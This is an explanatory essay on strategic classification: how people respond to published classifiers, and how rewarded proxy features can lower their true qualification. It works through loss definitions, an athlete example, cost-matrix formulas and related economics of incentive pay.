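# Proxy features that lower the true label when people respond to a classifier

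## What it means for a proxy to move against the true label

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes based on measurements. Banks use classifiers to decide on loans, employers to screen applicants, and universities to select students. In these uses, the cases are people, and the classifier outputs 1 to accept a person or 0 to reject them. The measurements are the person's features, such as income, number of past defaults or a test score. The classifier h takes these features as a list of numbers, x, and outputs a decision, h(x).

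The bank wants to know whether the applicant will repay, and that fact is the applicant's true label. If the features determine the true label, it is a function of them, f*(x), which equals 1 for a qualified person and 0 for an unqualified one. Often they do not determine it, because two applicants can submit identical files and only one of them repays. The true label is then a random variable, Y. Many true labels are based on a true score, such as expected repayment, and show only whether that score is above a threshold. When the bank makes its decision, it can see only the features, and it rewards some of them, called proxy features, because they have tended to go along with repayment.

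A classifier can accept an unqualified person, which is a false positive, or reject a qualified one, which is a false negative. To keep both errors rare, designers usually learn the rule from labelled examples, which are past cases whose true labels are now known. A program searches among candidate rules for one that makes few errors on those cases. The rule should do about as well on new people if they resemble the people in the past cases. That condition can fail when people know the rule and want to pass it.

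### A published rule and the people who respond to it

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard account of this failure and opens with an example from school admissions. A student's success correlates highly with the number of books in the parents' home, so a program that learned from past students would reward books. Books are fairly cheap, so parents who know about the rule can fill an attic with them before the admissions round and never open one. This raises the feature without making the child any better prepared.

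Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury receives labelled examples and publishes a classifier. Contestant, who starts with features x, sees the classifier and may then change x to x' at a cost c(x, x'). The classifier then decides on x'. Contestant's payoff is the value of the decision minus the cost, and the best response is the x' that maximizes this payoff. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0. Someone the classifier already accepts keeps x. Someone it rejects moves to the lowest-cost x' that it accepts if that cost is below 1, and otherwise keeps x.

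Jury wins when the decision on x' matches the true label of the original x. This target is sensible in the books example because the school wants children who were already well prepared, and buying novels that nobody reads doesn't change which children those are.

Hardt and colleagues defend the assumption that people know the rule by arguing that it is hard to keep secret: information leaks, outsiders can infer much of the rule from its decisions, and regulation sometimes requires disclosure. Podimata (2025), in her survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, considers the assumption useful for working out the worst case but far from realistic, since people adapt to these systems but seldom know the whole rule. The worst case is still a reasonable starting point for a designer.

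### Gaming, improvement and deterioration

In the game of Jury and Contestant, every response is gaming, meaning that it changes the classifier's decision but not the true label. Many real responses change the true label too. Podimata contrasts an applicant who switches schools to get a better class rank with one who studies more to pass the admission threshold. Both raise a feature that the university rewards, but the second applicant also becomes a better student. A response that raises the true label or the true score is an improvement.

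The remaining possibility, called deterioration here, is that the response lowers the true label or the true score. The literature has had no settled name for it, and the reason can be seen in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019), which gave the field its formal distinction between gaming and improvement. The paper informally describes gaming as a response that changes the prediction but not the true label. Under its wider formal definition, a classifier incentivises improvement if people's responses raise the average true label, and gaming otherwise. Gaming therefore includes classifiers that lower the average true label as well as those that leave it unchanged, such as one that leads people to buy books.

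The average change can be positive even when some people are made worse off. Suppose that out of 100 people who respond to a classifier, 30 become qualified and 10 lose a qualification they had. The average change is +0.2, so by the definition the classifier incentivises improvement. That may be a fair judgement of the classifier as a whole, but Miller and colleagues also define the quantity for people with a given set of features, and that version is the one to use for identifying who is harmed.

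Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, come closer to treating deterioration as a separate case. They criticise earlier work for conflating the fact that the true label can change with the wish that it change favourably. They point out that if the only goal is to predict correctly, a change in either direction can cause errors.

### Two ways of counting an error

Whether deterioration shows up in a classifier's error rate depends on which true label one compares the decision with. The strategic loss for one person is

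1[h(x') ≠ f*(x)]

and the improvement loss is

1[h(x') ≠ f*(x')].

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so averaging either loss over everybody gives an error rate. Both losses use the decision made after the response, but the strategic loss compares it with the true label before the response, while the improvement loss compares it with the true label after the response. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) give the same pair of losses for random labels in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*.

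If a person doesn't move, x' equals x and the two losses are equal. People move only to get accepted, so h(x') is always 1 for those who move. That leaves four cases.

| True label before | True label after | Response | Strategic loss | Improvement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | gaming by an unqualified person | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | improvement | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | a qualified person gets past a wrongful rejection | 0 | 0 |
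| 1 | 0 | deterioration | 0 | 1 |

The strategic loss does not depend on f*(x'), the person's true label after the move, so it does not reflect the change in the last row. It also counts the acceptance in the second row as an error, even though that person earned a qualification.

In each row of the table, the improvement loss minus the strategic loss equals f*(x) − f*(x'). Averaged over the population, the improvement error rate minus the strategic error rate is therefore the share of people who deteriorate minus the share who improve, which is the measure of Miller and colleagues with its sign reversed. In the example of the 100 people, the strategic error rate would be 20 percentage points above the improvement error rate. This gap gives only the net figure, so a designer who saw that the improvement error rate was lower might mistakenly conclude that nobody had been harmed.

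The right loss depends on what the movement from x to x' consists of. In the strategic setting, x' is a point that the person can "pretend" to be, as Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025) put it in *PAC Learning with Improvements*. Someone who pretends still has their old features, and so their old label, but if they have really changed, the old label is out of date. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), who study loans in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, therefore measure error against what would happen after the change, such as whether an applicant would repay if their salary rose from one level to another. Real populations contain both kinds of response, and Naggita's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, studies people who can both game and improve.

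In the improvement loss, f*(x') has to mean the label this person would have after the change, which can differ from the label of people who had features x' all along. Children from homes with many books do well, but that doesn't mean a child will do well once the books arrive. Shrivastava and colleagues assume that the relation between features and outcomes in the original data still holds after people change their features. They defend this assumption for features that are substantive credentials or investments in skill. Under the same assumption, buying books and leaving them in the attic would count as an improvement.

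Their model also shows how easily a model's assumptions can rule out deterioration. It assumes that the chance of being qualified never falls when a feature rises, and that people who respond never lower any feature. A response can therefore only maintain or improve a person's qualification, as they note. For deterioration to occur, one of these assumptions must fail. Either raising the rewarded feature directly lowers the chance of being qualified, or the person lets another feature fall in order to raise it.

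### The athlete

Attias and colleagues describe the second route in a short remark on their loss function. Their model resembles the game of Jury and Contestant. Each person has an improvement set, Δ(x), of points they can reach at a cost smaller than the value of acceptance. Someone whom the classifier rejects moves to a point in Δ(x) that it accepts, if there is one. People know h but not f*, so they cannot deliberately choose points that are truly better. Despite the name, the definition does not require the points in an improvement set to be better.

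Remark 2.1 in the paper describes how a person can start out qualified but rejected, with f*(x) = 1 and h(x) = 0, and end up accepted but unqualified, with f*(x') = 0 and h(x') = 1. In the paper's example, the true label depends on endurance, such as the ability to run a marathon, while the classifier uses strength, such as sprinting power. Training for strength increases it but, according to the paper, often reduces endurance.

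The remark gives no numbers, so this example uses invented ones. An athlete is truly qualified if her endurance is at least 60, but the classifier accepts anyone whose sprint power is at least 50. An athlete with endurance 62 and sprint power 44 is therefore qualified but rejected. Suppose acceptance is worth the training to her, so she trains for power. By the next trial, her sprint power has risen to 50 and her endurance has fallen to 59. The classifier now accepts her, although she is no longer qualified.

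Under the strategic loss, this acceptance is correct because the decision is 1 and her label before training was 1. Under the improvement loss, it is an error because her label is now 0. The improvement loss better matches the selectors' situation, since they have accepted an athlete who can no longer do what they were selecting for, although she could before they published the rule.

A second athlete starts with endurance 66 and the same sprint power of 44. The same training adds 6 points of power and takes away 3 of endurance, so he finishes at 63 and 50. He was qualified before the training and still is, so accepting him counts as correct under both losses, even though his true score has fallen. The improvement loss reflects deterioration only when it moves a person from qualified to unqualified, so a designer who cares about the lost endurance itself has to measure endurance. Neither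 loss penalizes the classifier for the training he had to do to prove he was qualified when he already was.

A squad of ten has endurance scores of 61, 62 and so on up to 70, and everyone has sprint power 44. Before anyone trains, the classifier rejects all ten, and every rejection is a false negative. After the same training, their endurance runs from 58 to 67, and the classifier accepts everyone. The strategic error rate falls from 100% to zero, but two of the ten are now unqualified, so the improvement error rate is 20%. A designer who tracked only the strategic error rate would think the rule had become perfect.

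Attias and colleagues attribute the problem to the classifier's false positives. The rule would wrongly accept an athlete with endurance 59 and sprint power 50 even if nobody responded to it, but when people do respond, qualified people move to that point. If a classifier instead accepts only points that are truly qualified, nobody can become unqualified by moving to one of them. Their loss favors such classifiers. When a person could move to several accepted points, the loss counts an error if any of them is unqualified, because the designer does not know which one the person will choose, and the unqualified one may take the least effort.

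The example simplifies the physiology. Sports scientists speak of an "interference effect" between strength and endurance training, but *The effects, mechanisms, and influencing factors of concurrent strength and endurance training*, a review, defines it as smaller gains than either kind would produce alone, not as a loss. The meta-analysis *Concurrent Strength and Endurance Training* found blunted gains in lower-body strength among men but not women. It also found smaller improvements in maximal oxygen uptake, a common measure of endurance capacity, but only in untrained people. *Effect of Strength and Endurance Training Sequence on Endurance Performance* recommends that endurance athletes add strength work to their weekly routine. So an athlete who added sprint training to her usual running would probably not drop from 62 to 59. The drop is more plausible if she gave up running hours to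 make room for the sprints, but the reasoning about the two losses holds either way.

### Goodhart's law and the difference between selecting and changing

People often call cases like this examples of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the law covers. Two require only that somebody select cases with high values of the measure. A third arises when somebody intervenes in the system, and the fourth when other agents with their own goals react to the measure.

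Selection alone can make a measure diverge from the goal. If the measure M is the goal G plus noise, cases with a very high M tend to have both a high G and high noise, so their G is predictably lower than their M. If G and the noise follow bell curves centred on zero with equal spread, a case with M = 2 has an expected G of 1. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone, which produces a team of tall players but not the best players available.

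El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form occurs depends on how often the noise, meaning the difference between the measure and the goal, takes extreme values. If the noise follows a bell curve, the correlation between measure and goal fades extremely slowly as selection tightens. If extreme noise is common enough relative to extreme values of the goal, the correlation turns negative among the top scorers. They suggest that a measure with a correlation of 0.9 to the goal may not be safe for selecting any group narrower than about the top half. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that noise and goal are independent, and construct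 a case where the noise is largest when the goal is lowest. In that case, selecting for higher scores on the measure drives the expected value of the goal towards its minimum.

Even in that case nobody has become worse, because selection changes who is accepted without changing anyone's true label. The athlete's case is different because the rule led her to change, and the change made her unqualified. The closest match in Manheim and Garrabrant's catalogue is the "Cobra effect". The name comes from a story about colonial India, which they treat as doubtful history. In the story, the authorities paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the money, and the number of snakes grew.

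The two mechanisms can look alike, because both leave a group of accepted people who score well on the proxy and poorly on the quality it is meant to measure. Telling them apart requires following the same people from before the rule to after it. Data collected from athletes who had never heard of the sprint test would show how many fast runners lack endurance. The athlete from the example would also appear in those data, but with endurance 62 and sprint power 44, as a qualified person whom the rule wrongly rejects.

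## Calculating whether a response raises or lowers the true label

Tracking the same people before and after a rule takes effect shows how the rule changed them, but only after any harm has happened. A designer can often predict the direction of the change beforehand from the classifier's weights on the features, the effect of each feature on the true score, and how hard it is for people to change the features, separately and together. The designer chooses the weights but needs causal evidence for the effects. The difficulty of changing features is easy to overlook, but it determines whether the athlete's true score rises or falls.

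### The response to a score

Start with a designer who rewards people in proportion to a score, as a lender does when a better credit score brings a lower interest rate. The score is a weighted sum of the features, wᵀx = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where w is the list of weights. The true score is a weighted sum too, w*ᵀx, and its weight w*ᵢ is the amount by which the true score rises when feature i rises by one unit and the others stay put. A person changes the features by a, from x to x' = x + a, and pays the cost

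½aᵀCa.

C is a matrix, a symmetric table of numbers. With two features, the cost is ½(C₁₁a₁² + 2C₁₂a₁a₂ + C₂₂a₂²). C₁₁ and C₂₂ determine the cost of changing each feature alone, and because the changes are squared, each further unit adds more cost than the last. If the interaction term C₁₂ is positive, the cost of raising both features together is higher than the sum of the separate costs, and if it is negative, the cost is lower. The model also requires C to be positive definite, so any change has a positive cost.

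The person picks the change that maximizes the gain in score minus the cost, wᵀa − ½aᵀCa. At the maximum, a little more of any feature would add exactly as much to the cost as to the score. That condition reads Ca = w, so the best response is

a = C⁻¹w,

where C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. The true score then changes by

w*ᵀC⁻¹w.

If this number is negative, the response is a deterioration. The number doesn't depend on the starting features x, so everyone with the same costs moves by the same amount in the same direction. If the true score is not a weighted sum, w* stands for the score's slopes at the person's starting point, and the formula holds only for small changes.

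If the designer sets w equal to w*, the classifier rewards each feature exactly as much as it affects the true score, and this cannot lower the true score of anyone who understands the rule. The change is w*ᵀC⁻¹w*, which is positive for every positive definite C. To use this rule, the designer must measure every feature that matters, and the selectors in the athlete's case never measured endurance.

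### The response to a cut-off

A classifier that only accepts or rejects gives people a different problem. Someone whose score lies g below the cut-off gains nothing by raising it by less than g, and nothing extra by raising it further. She looks for the cheapest change with wᵀa = g. In the cheapest change, every feature must yield the same gain in score per unit of extra cost, since otherwise she could save by shifting effort from one to another. So a is again a multiple of C⁻¹w, and the requirement wᵀa = g fixes the multiple:

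a = g·C⁻¹w / (wᵀC⁻¹w), at a cost of g² / (2wᵀC⁻¹w).

The true score changes by g·w*ᵀC⁻¹w / (wᵀC⁻¹w). Both g and wᵀC⁻¹w are positive, so the change has the same sign as w*ᵀC⁻¹w, just as it does for a score. A designer can check this sign once, and it will hold for any cut-off.

The cut-off determines who moves and how far. If acceptance is worth B, people respond when the cost is at most B, which means when the gap g is at most √(2B·wᵀC⁻¹w). Within that range, the change in the true score is proportional to g. When the change is negative, the true score falls most for people whose gap is just within the limit, while people slightly further from the cut-off don't move and keep the same true score.

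Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, derive the same direction of movement from a different cost, the square root of aᵀCa. With this cost, doubling the gap doubles the cost of closing it instead of quadrupling it. Acceptance in their model raises the decision from −1 to +1, a gain of 2, so people move if the cost of closing the gap, g/√(wᵀC⁻¹w), is at most 2.

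### When no response can lower the true score

Suppose the features do not interact, so that C is diagonal. The change in the true score is then Σ w*ᵢwᵢ/Cᵢᵢ. Each Cᵢᵢ is positive, so the sum cannot be negative if no weight in w or w* is negative. Shrivastava and colleagues get their guarantee against deterioration from the same conditions, though the cost in their model rises linearly with each feature. No feature falls under either cost, but people respond differently. Under a linear cost, people facing a cut-off raise only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to unit cost, while under the quadratic cost they raise all the rewarded features.

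Each of the conditions can fail. A negative entry in w* means that raising that feature directly lowers the true score. For example, a lender might reward income and the number of credit accounts equally, w = (1, 1), because past borrowers with many accounts repaid well. If opening another account makes repayment less likely, w* might be (1, −2), and with unit costs the true score changes by 1 − 2 = −1. A negative entry in w can also lower the true score, by leading people to reduce a feature that raises it. An employer that deducts points for months out of work may lead an applicant to drop a course that would have made her better at the job.

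A designer who has good estimates of w* can catch both problems by checking whether any feature's weight in the classifier has the opposite sign from its weight in w*. This check misses problems caused by interacting costs. The athlete's sprint power had a weight of 1 in the classifier and 0 in the true score, and her endurance had a weight of 0 in the classifier and 1 in the true score, so neither feature had weights with opposite signs.

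### Complements and substitutes

Miller and colleagues give a small example of an interaction. A feature X causes the true score Y, and Y causes a second feature Z. Y is X plus noise, and Z is Y plus more noise. X might be hours of practice, Y programming skill and Z the mark in a coding test. The classifier scores people on Z alone. Raising Z directly is pure gaming, because it doesn't change Y. But people can also change X, and whether they do depends on the costs. With the cost matrix C scaled so that C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1, the best response raises Z by C₁₁ and changes X by −C₁₂. Y therefore also changes by −C₁₂.

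If C₁₂ is negative, the two efforts are complements, meaning that doing one makes the other easier. People then practise more to raise their marks, so the classifier improves them even though it uses no causal feature. Miller and colleagues use the example to make this point. If C₁₂ is positive, the efforts are substitutes, meaning that doing one makes the other harder. The same classifier then lowers the true score, because memorizing answers takes time away from practice.

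The athlete's case has the same structure. Let endurance be feature 1 and sprint power feature 2, with C₁₁ = 1, C₂₂ = 1.25 and C₁₂ = 0.5. These numbers are invented, like the earlier scores. They give C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1, and if she responds to a score based on sprint power alone, she loses 0.5 units of endurance for each unit of power she gains. She needs 6 more units of power, and the table shows what the cost would be for different changes in endurance.

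| Change in sprint power | Change in endurance | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| +6 | 0 | 22.5 |
| +6 | −1 | 20 |
| +6 | −2 | 18.5 |
| +6 | −3 | 18 |
| +6 | −4 | 18.5 |

Her lowest-cost option costs 18 and reduces her endurance by 3 units. Once she has added 6 units of power, keeping the last unit or so of endurance costs her about 3 per unit, so she lets some go. The saving from each further unit shrinks as her endurance falls, and it reaches zero when she has lost 3 units. If acceptance is worth 20 to her, she trains, but only because she can let her endurance fall. Holding it at 62 would cost 22.5, which is more than acceptance is worth to her, so she would rather stay rejected and qualified.

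With C₁₂ = −0.5 instead, her lowest-cost route to 6 more units of power would add 3 units of endurance, again at a cost of 18. With no interaction, it would leave endurance unchanged and the cost would be 22.5. Interactions of either sign can therefore lower the cost of reaching a cut-off. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, for any cost matrix and any non-trivial classifier, some small change to one interaction lowers everybody's cost of responding. The improving athlete and the deteriorating one show the same gain in sprint power at the same cost, so the selectors could not work out which of the two they are producing from sprint times alone, however much data they had.

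Chen and colleagues' model leaves out this danger. They divide the features people can change into improvable ones, which affect the true label, and manipulable ones, which do not, and they assume that costs never interact across the two groups. Miller's example and the athlete example both depend on such an interaction.

Suppose the selectors add endurance to the score, making it t·endurance + sprint power. The best response then changes endurance in proportion to 1.25t − 0.5, so endurance rises only if t exceeds 0.4. At t = 0.3, athletes still lose endurance even though the selectors reward it, because the extra sprint training lowers endurance by more than the reward raises it.

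### Actions that move several features at once

People choose actions, such as a training plan or a purchase, and an action often moves several features together. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, build this in through an effort matrix M. Each column of M stands for one action and lists how much a unit of it changes every feature, including features that the designer cannot see. A person who chooses the efforts a moves from x to x + Ma and pays ½ times the sum of the squared efforts. If V is a matrix that blanks out the hidden features, the best response is a = MᵀVw, and the true score changes by

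w*ᵀMMᵀVw.

This is the earlier formula with MMᵀ in place of C⁻¹. The two descriptions are equivalent when the actions can move the features in every direction. Suppose the athlete has two actions. A unit of distance running adds 1 to endurance, and a unit of sprint training adds 1 to sprint power and subtracts 0.5 from endurance. MMᵀ is then the inverse of the cost matrix used above. To gain 6 units of power, she does 6 units of sprint training at a cost of ½·36 = 18 and loses 3 units of endurance. To keep her endurance unchanged, she would also need 3 units of running, which would raise the cost to ½·(36 + 9) = 22.5. The effort matrix is often easier to fill in than the cost matrix, because a designer who finds it hard to guess an "interaction cost" can ask a coach what each kind of training does.

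Shavit and colleagues illustrate the model with a car insurer. The insurer sees whether a customer owns a car, drives a minivan and has a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively the customer drives. The licence and defensive driving each lower the expected cost of accidents by one unit, and the other two features have no effect. Customers can buy a new car, which raises their defensive driving by 2 because they want to protect it. They can also learn to ride a motorcycle, which earns them the licence but makes them more reckless, lowering their defensive driving by 2.

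If the insurer rewards the licence, customers learn to ride, and the true score changes by 1 − 2 = −1. Rewarding the licence does harm even though it is a causal feature with a positive effect. If the insurer rewards car ownership, which causes nothing, customers buy cars and the true score rises by 2. So a designer cannot establish that a rule is safe just by showing that each feature it rewards is causal and beneficial. The actions that raise those features must also have no harmful side effects on anything else in the true score. Information about those side effects is in the hidden rows of M, not in the weights w* for the visible features.

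In this model, only a fraction p of people respond, so the average change is p times what it would be if everyone responded, and it has the same sign.

### The same problem in the economics of pay

Economists studied this problem in employment contracts well before computer scientists studied it in classifiers. The standard treatment is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), from which Miller and colleagues take the idea of complementary efforts. In their model, an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of the paper's examples is the proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

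In the model, the teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills, which the school can measure, and t₂ into higher-order thinking, which it cannot. B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more of each. The best bonus on test scores has the sign of

B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂.

Applying the best-response formula to a reward on the first feature alone gives the same expression, multiplied by a positive number. If the efforts are substitutes and B₁ is small enough, the best bonus is negative, even though the school values basic skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a negative bonus is useless when workers can freely lower their measured performance. The best policy may then be not to reward a useful activity, even one the employer can measure perfectly. The athlete's selectors face the same problem. Rewarding sprint power alone does harm because they place no value on sprint power itself, and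 if they penalized it, she could run slowly at the trial.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people do some work without being rewarded for it. In their example, teachers teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus for it, and a badly chosen bonus can make them stop. If a group starts with none of the desired quality, responding to the classifier can't reduce it.

The effect of a small reward depends on how closely the efforts substitute for each other. In one version of the model, how hard the work is depends only on total attention, so a worker doesn't mind how he splits it between tasks. A home-remodelling contractor on a fixed price will divide his attention between speed and careful work however the owner likes. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, shifts all of his attention to speed, so the best contract has no such bonus. For the athlete, a small reward does only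 a small amount of damage, because each further unit of effort is harder to shift than the last.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence about the contracts firms choose. At the time, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. That fits the theory, since a manager who doesn't own the restaurant has less reason to look after its long-term value, and a sales bonus would weaken that reason further. But these comparisons aren't direct evidence that bonuses lower quality, because nobody measured quality before and after a bonus was introduced.

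Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk, which is the noise in the measure. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, state Baker's measure of distortion as the angle between two vectors, one listing what each action adds to the true score and the other what each adds to the measured score. If the vectors point the same way, the measure is undistorted. Rewarding the measured score has no effect on the true score at 90 degrees and lowers it beyond 90 degrees. For the athlete, running adds 1 to endurance and 0 to sprint power, while sprint training adds −0.5 to endurance and 1 to sprint power, so the angle is about 117 degrees. The comparison has to be between the effects of actions, as in Kaarbøe and Olsen's model, where the cost of each action is separate.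 Comparing the weights on the features gives exactly 90 degrees, which wrongly implies that rewarding sprint power won't reduce her endurance.

Kaarbøe and Olsen add that w should include everything people expect to gain from a feature. For example, teachers may try to raise test scores even if their school pays no bonus for them, because good scores suggest talent and lead to a raise or a better class later. So even when a classifier puts only a small weight on a feature, people may already be working hard to change it for other reasons.

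### Starting from a point where the easy gains have gone

The essay *Constructing Goodhart* reaches a related conclusion without a cost function. In its example, managers judge a nail factory by the number of nails it makes. Buying another machine raises the count without changing the size of the nails, so the count is a good guide to how many machines to buy. Smaller moulds also raise the count, but they shrink the nails. If the factory is making giant, useless nails, a smaller mould improves both number and size.

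The essay argues that real factories are rarely in that state. Everyone agrees to a change that improves one thing and makes nothing else worse, so such changes get used up. The factory is then at a Pareto optimum, where no objective can improve unless another gets worse, so pushing a proxy must worsen something else. The total may not fall at first, since a factory with a perfectionist culture may have been making too few nails, but it will fall if the pushing continues.

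A reader's comment under the essay, corrected by another reader, gives a simple example. The goal is to maximize x + y, but only x can be measured, and x² + y² cannot exceed 2. Anyone well inside this circle can raise x without lowering y, which raises the total. The total is highest, at 2, when x = y = 1. Raising x from there to its maximum of √2 forces y down to 0 and reduces the total to about 1.41. The same incentive to raise x can therefore help one person and harm another, depending on where they start. An incentive can look good in a trial with beginners but do damage among people who are already near their limits.

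At a Pareto optimum, improving one thing must make something else worse, but not necessarily the true score. The athlete could keep her endurance by spending 22.5 instead of 18, which would leave her less free time in the evenings. The designer still needs to know the costs to find out whether the true score will fall.

### Groups that know different parts of the rule

Everything so far assumes that people know w. If they instead believe the weights are ŵ, the same derivation shows that the true score changes by w*ᵀC⁻¹ŵ. For example, if a score adds endurance and sprint power with equal weight, athletes who know this gain 0.75 units of endurance. Those who have heard only about the sprint test act as if the score were sprint power alone and lose 0.5 units of endurance.

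Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2022), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, work out where such beliefs come from and what they do to different groups. The designer keeps the rule secret, and people infer it from the features and scores of their peers. A group whose members all have the same value for some feature learns nothing about its weight, and the model assumes they leave it alone. Group g therefore knows only a part of the rule, Π_g w, where the matrix Π_g projects w onto the directions in which the group's members differ. With a cost matrix A_g for each group, its members change their features by A_g⁻¹Π_g w and their true score by

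w*ᵀA_g⁻¹Π_g w.

The designer in this model knows w* and chooses the rule, with a weight vector of length 1, that maximizes the sum of the two groups' improvements. That rule is proportional to (Π₁A₁⁻¹ + Π₂A₂⁻¹)w*, and Bechavod and colleagues show that it can still make one group worse.

Their example has two features, and the true score depends only on the second. Group 1 knows only how the rule trades one feature against the other, and for its members the two efforts are substitutes. Group 2 knows only the weight on the first feature, and for its members the efforts are complements. The best rule, before scaling, is (−1.25, 1.5). The negative weight on the first feature helps group 1, whose members can raise the second feature with little effort by letting the first one fall. Members of group 2 see only that the rule penalizes the first feature, so they lower it, and because their efforts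 are complements, the second falls as well. Group 1 gains 4.125 and group 2 loses 5/16, or about 0.31. The designer accepts this loss because the rule maximizes the total.

Bechavod and colleagues attribute deterioration to differences in cost. They state that neither group can deteriorate if the two cost matrices are proportional, and they conclude that differences in information alone cannot cause it. An example contradicts this. Suppose both groups have the same cost, ½(a₁² + a₂²), and w* = (1, 4). Group 1 knows only the weight on the first feature, and group 2 knows only how the rule trades the two features off. The welfare-maximizing rule is proportional to (−0.5, 1.5). Group 2 gains 3, while group 1 sees a penalty on the first feature, lowers it by 0.5 and loses 0.5. The example also fails the general condition for safety that the paper proves first. The error is in the proof for proportional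 costs, which treats the product of two projections as positive semidefinite because its eigenvalues are not negative. That step is valid for symmetric matrices, but the product of two projections usually isn't symmetric.

Some guarantees do hold:

- Proportional costs are enough if each group knows the weights on certain features exactly and nothing about the rest.
- Neither group deteriorates if their knowledge does not overlap at all (the two subspaces are orthogonal), whatever their costs.
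- If everyone knows the whole rule and the designer publishes w* itself, every group improves.
- Publishing w* is also safe with partial knowledge, as long as changes in the directions a group knows about do not interact in cost with changes in the directions it doesn't.

Bechavod and colleagues read the third of these as an argument for transparency. The argument is good for a designer who uses w*, but it does not carry over to the welfare-maximizing rule. If both groups in their example knew the whole rule, the designer would choose a different rule, and group 2 would still lose 0.125 before scaling. So either a difference in costs or a difference in information can cause the harm by itself.

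They also ran simulations on two public datasets, credit card clients in Taiwan and the Adult census dataset. They estimated w* by regression, split each population in two in several ways, and assumed each group's knowledge was limited to the five directions in which its members varied most. With equal costs, both groups improved in every split, though often by different amounts. The table gives the gap between the two groups' improvements and the theory's upper limit on that gap, the distance between Π₁w* and Π₂w*.

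| Data | The two groups | Gap in improvement | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan credit | aged 25 or under; over 25 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Taiwan credit | graduate school and college; high school | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Taiwan credit | married; not married | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Adult | aged 35 or under; over 35 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Adult | Western countries; all others | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Adult | high school or more; less | 0.20 | 0.77 |

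When Bechavod and colleagues drew each entry of the cost matrices uniformly between −1 and 1, the improvement of one education group in the Taiwan data went from just under 0.5 to more than 1.5, and one of the two age groups deteriorated. (They identify it as the younger group in one place and the older in another.) The size of these effects means little, because the model requires positive definite matrices, and a large matrix drawn this way is almost never positive definite without further adjustment.

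These simulations don't show how often deterioration happens. The features are real, but the formula generated the responses; they weren't observed in borrowers. Setting equal costs also treats features such as age, which nobody can change, as being as easy to change as any other. The simulations do suggest that the answer is sensitive to the costs, which a lender is less likely to have data on than any other part of the calculation.

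### People who respond imperfectly

If people made exact best responses, they would either move precisely to the cut-off or not move at all, so scores would pile up at the cut-off and thin out to nothing just below it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, looked for this pattern in earlier studies and mostly did not find it. American credit scores from 2003 show no jump at 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds to the next half star. Scores in New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass marks, but this was because teachers nudged marks upwards, and the jump disappeared after grading reforms in 2012.

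Jagadeesan and colleagues propose that each person best-responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule, with errors that average out to zero. For a score, the average change in the true score is the same as before, because each person's response is proportional to the weights they believe in, but individual changes vary around that average. Suppose the selectors set t at 0.5, which should raise endurance by 0.125. If half the athletes think t is 0.2 and half think it is 0.8, the first half lose 0.25 and the second half gain 0.5. The average change is still 0.125, even though endurance has fallen for half the squad.

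Mistaken beliefs about a cut-off can hurt people without getting them accepted. Suppose the athlete believes 49 is enough. She trains up to 49, her endurance drops from 62 to 59.5, and the classifier rejects her. Training has made her unqualified, so her rejection is not an error under the improvement loss. It is an error under the strategic loss, but it would have been one even if she hadn't trained. Comparing the two error rates gives the right net figure only if everyone who changes their features is accepted. When an athlete misjudges the cut-off and becomes unqualified as she did, the improvement error rate falls.

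People may also judge the effort of a response imprecisely. Miller and colleagues allow for this by assuming only that a response achieves at least some fraction ε of the best possible payoff. If acceptance were worth 25 to the athlete, her best response would leave her with 7, and holding her endurance steady would leave her with 2.5, about 36% of that. For any ε below this, the model permits both responses, and the sign formula can't predict which one she will choose. The formula predicts well only when the easy, harmful response has a clearly higher payoff than the alternatives, as it does when acceptance is worth 20.

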